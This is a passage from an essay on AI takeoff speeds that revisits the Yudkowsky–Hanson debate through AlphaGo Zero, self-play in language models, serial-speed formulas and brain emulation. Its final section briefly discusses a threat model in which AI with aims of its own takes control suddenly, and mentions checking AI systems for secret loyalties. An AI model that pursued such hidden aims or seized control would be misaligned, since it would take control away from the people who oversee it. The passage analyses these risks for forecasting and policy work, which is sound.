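The survey could also miss the kind of jump AI seems to produce. The transformer's advantage grew with model size, so no record jumped on a single day. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that examples of big, lumpy innovations could change his mind, especially evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates. Neither the survey nor the compute models provide that evidence. AI Impacts last updated the survey substantially in April 2020, and since then lumpiness has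 received much less attention than the returns to research.

### What AlphaGo Zero did without people

The compute models hardly distinguish content from architecture, because they count both as software. Yet Yudkowsky and Hanson had one of their clearest exchanges about this distinction in October 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go after three days of playing only against itself. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had used separate networks to suggest moves and to judge positions, while the new one used a single network and ran on four of Google's AI chips. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side of that debate. Players had built up knowledge of Go for centuries, and DeepMind got a stronger program by discarding all of it. DeepMind also hadn't needed an economy of suppliers for specialized parts.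 In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without improving their own code. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress.

Yudkowsky also anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system with known rules. A program can generate as many games as it needs, but it can't discover the facts of chemistry or law by playing against itself. He answered that people took centuries to learn Go even though they knew the rules. He thought anyone whose argument relied on the outside world being hard to learn should write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

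Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more of computer science's many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. In his experience, people solve most real problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and the details of the combination matter more than any one tool. He had never ruled out the discovery of another simple tool, but he doubted that simple tools would ever be enough for a system as broad as the world economy. He thought the best evidence would be how complicated such systems turned out to be.

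Language models were the first AI systems broad enough to test this, and they partly support each side. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, commented on Yudkowsky's post that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. A simple, standard transformer with a lot of compute had beaten many specialized programs at their own tasks. This is evidence against Hanson's prediction that breadth would require a complicated design.

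But unlike AlphaGo Zero, these models learned from what people had written. Chinchilla's training text came to roughly a trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 24,000 years to read it all. Yudkowsky had expected a simple learning algorithm and Hanson an enormous amount of accumulated content, and these models had both. Hanson mistakenly thought that people would have to organize the content by hand, as they had for Cyc.

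Later work reduced the need for human examples. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by trying mathematics and programming problems and getting rewards for correct answers, without first seeing people's worked solutions. Its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. A few months later, in *Absolute Zero*, Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a model make up its own programming problems as well as solve them, with a computer checking the answers.

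Both experiments applied self-play to models that had already learned from huge amounts of human text, so it added to that text rather than replacing it. Both also depended on answers that a computer can check, which makes mathematics and programming more like Go than most jobs are. The assumption Yudkowsky wanted people to write down, that the outside world is hard to learn without existing human knowledge, has therefore held up better than AlphaGo Zero alone would suggest. Many researchers study training data and self-play, but few are trying to work out what their results imply about takeoff.

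### More minds or better ones

Yudkowsky ranked better minds first, then bigger or faster ones, and more minds last. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly distinguished between a mind that is faster than a person, a large group of minds that work together, and a mind that thinks better. Many compute models don't separate these, because they represent better software mainly as more researchers.

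Davidson did use evidence about better minds when he estimated the gap between partial and full automation. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he noted that a human brain has about three times as many connections as a chimpanzee's. A model three times as large, with three times as much training data, takes about ten times the compute to train. If a chimpanzee couldn't do a fifth of human work even with the right training, ten times the compute might be enough to cross the whole gap. He also cited a correlation in which people with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher. Extrapolating to a brain three times as large gives roughly 60 points, but the correlation describes the much smaller differences between people.

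Davidson conceded that both arguments treat intelligence as a single scale on which more is better. AI's abilities are much more uneven than that. He estimated that language models would master some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less training compute than others. He also suggested that machines may already do over 80% of the mental tasks that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, and that the methods behind this were never going to lead to machines that can do everything. More compute could therefore keep adding to the tasks that AI does well without producing the kind of better mind Yudkowsky meant.

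More attempts can sometimes make up for a weaker model. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues had a language model try to fix real software bugs. It fixed 16% of them with one attempt each and 56% when it had 250 attempts at each bug, while the best system at the time fixed 43% in a single attempt. But the correct fix still has to be recognized among the 250 attempts, which automatic tests can do for software. On problems without such a test, Brown and colleagues found that the usual ways of choosing an answer stopped improving after a few hundred attempts. There is no such test for choosing a good research project either.

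Serial speed, the other advantage Yudkowsky emphasized, doesn't work like extra copies either. In Jones's equation, $n$ times as many researchers make progress $n^{\lambda}$ times as fast. Making every researcher $k$ times as fast is different. The same people do the same things in the same order, only sooner, so the combined effect is

$$k\,n^{\lambda}.$$

In Davidson and Houlden's example, a company replaces each researcher with 30 AIs that work 30 times as fast. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the formula gives a 164-fold speed-up, whereas counting the change only as 900 times as much labour would give a 30-fold one.

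However, the formula assumes that nobody has to wait for anything. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that training a leading model takes about three months, which would feel like 25 years to a researcher who thinks 100 times as fast as a person. If a fraction $w$ of a project's time goes to waiting that faster thought can't shorten, the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{w+(1-w)/k}.$$

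With $w = 0.2$ and $k = 100$, this is less than five. Fast minds would have a large advantage in mathematics, where they can check their ideas by thinking, and a much smaller one in work that depends on long experiments. They might also use the waiting time to plan better experiments, an effect that neither formula includes. Serial speed has received little attention in work on takeoff since 2008 compared with the number of copies.

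### Brain emulation today

Brain emulation was Hanson's main scenario, but the compute models leave it out. Research on it has continued, though *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it.

Emulating a brain requires a map of how its neurons connect and a way to find out how each one behaves. Researchers have complete wiring maps of the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons, and the largest for humans covers about a millionth of the brain. Recording activity is even harder, and nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while telling individual neurons apart.

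Brain mapping has become much cheaper, partly because AI now traces most of the connections. The cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so mapping one at that price would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron for the map alone to cost less than a billion dollars, the point at which Hanson expected a race to begin.

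In September 2026 a new fruit fly map drew a lot of public attention. The Janelia research campus, Google and their partners had mapped a male fly's brain and the rest of its central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*). The map includes over 166,000 neurons, and programmers soon used it to build simulations that played video games (Tom's Hardware, *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*).

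These demonstrations weren't emulations. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a wiring map shows how many connections there are between neurons, but not how strong each connection is, how long signals take, or how each neuron responds. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find relied on extra training to fill these gaps. The program that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned one song and couldn't play others. Simpler simulations can still be informative. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every simulated neuron the same properties, and their model still reproduced some simple behaviours.

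Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one modern chip could do the calculations for a simplified mouse brain, though it wouldn't have enough memory. Emulation still lacks the scans and, above all, the models of how neurons behave. This is close to the computing overhang that Hanson described at Jane Street in 2011. He thought it relatively unlikely, but it looks more likely now. AI will probably do most of what ems were supposed to do before anyone finds out whether that happens. The compute models still include a workforce of cheap copies, but the copies are AI systems instead of scanned people.

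### What a dominant system would want

Yudkowsky cared whether one system would come to dominate because its goals would then decide what happened to everyone else. The compute models have no variable for goals, although Davidson discussed how an AI's goals could change the outcome. If AI does what people want, he expected people to take about ten years to put it to work throughout the economy, even if its abilities took only three years to develop. They would be cautious, and workers who stood to lose their jobs would resist. If AI has other aims, it could take control suddenly. Davidson estimated a chance of about 15% that AI would become able to take control while adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy.

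The same curve of effective compute can therefore lead to a decade of economic change or to a sudden loss of control. How to give AI suitable goals, and how to tell whether it has them, became the subject of alignment research, a much larger field than takeoff modelling. The modellers had good reason to leave these questions to alignment researchers, since knowing how fast AI improves doesn't reveal what it will try to do.

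Other parts of the 2008 debate have moved into separate fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) treats dictatorships that rely on AI and the moral status of digital beings as problems in their own right. The concern about dictatorships resembles Shulman's worry about a project whose emulated workers all shared its ideology. *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, also from Forethought, proposes, among other things, checking AI systems for secret loyalties, sharing the most advanced systems with several groups, and having governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one independent provider. Governments can do this only if no laboratory has left the others too far behind.
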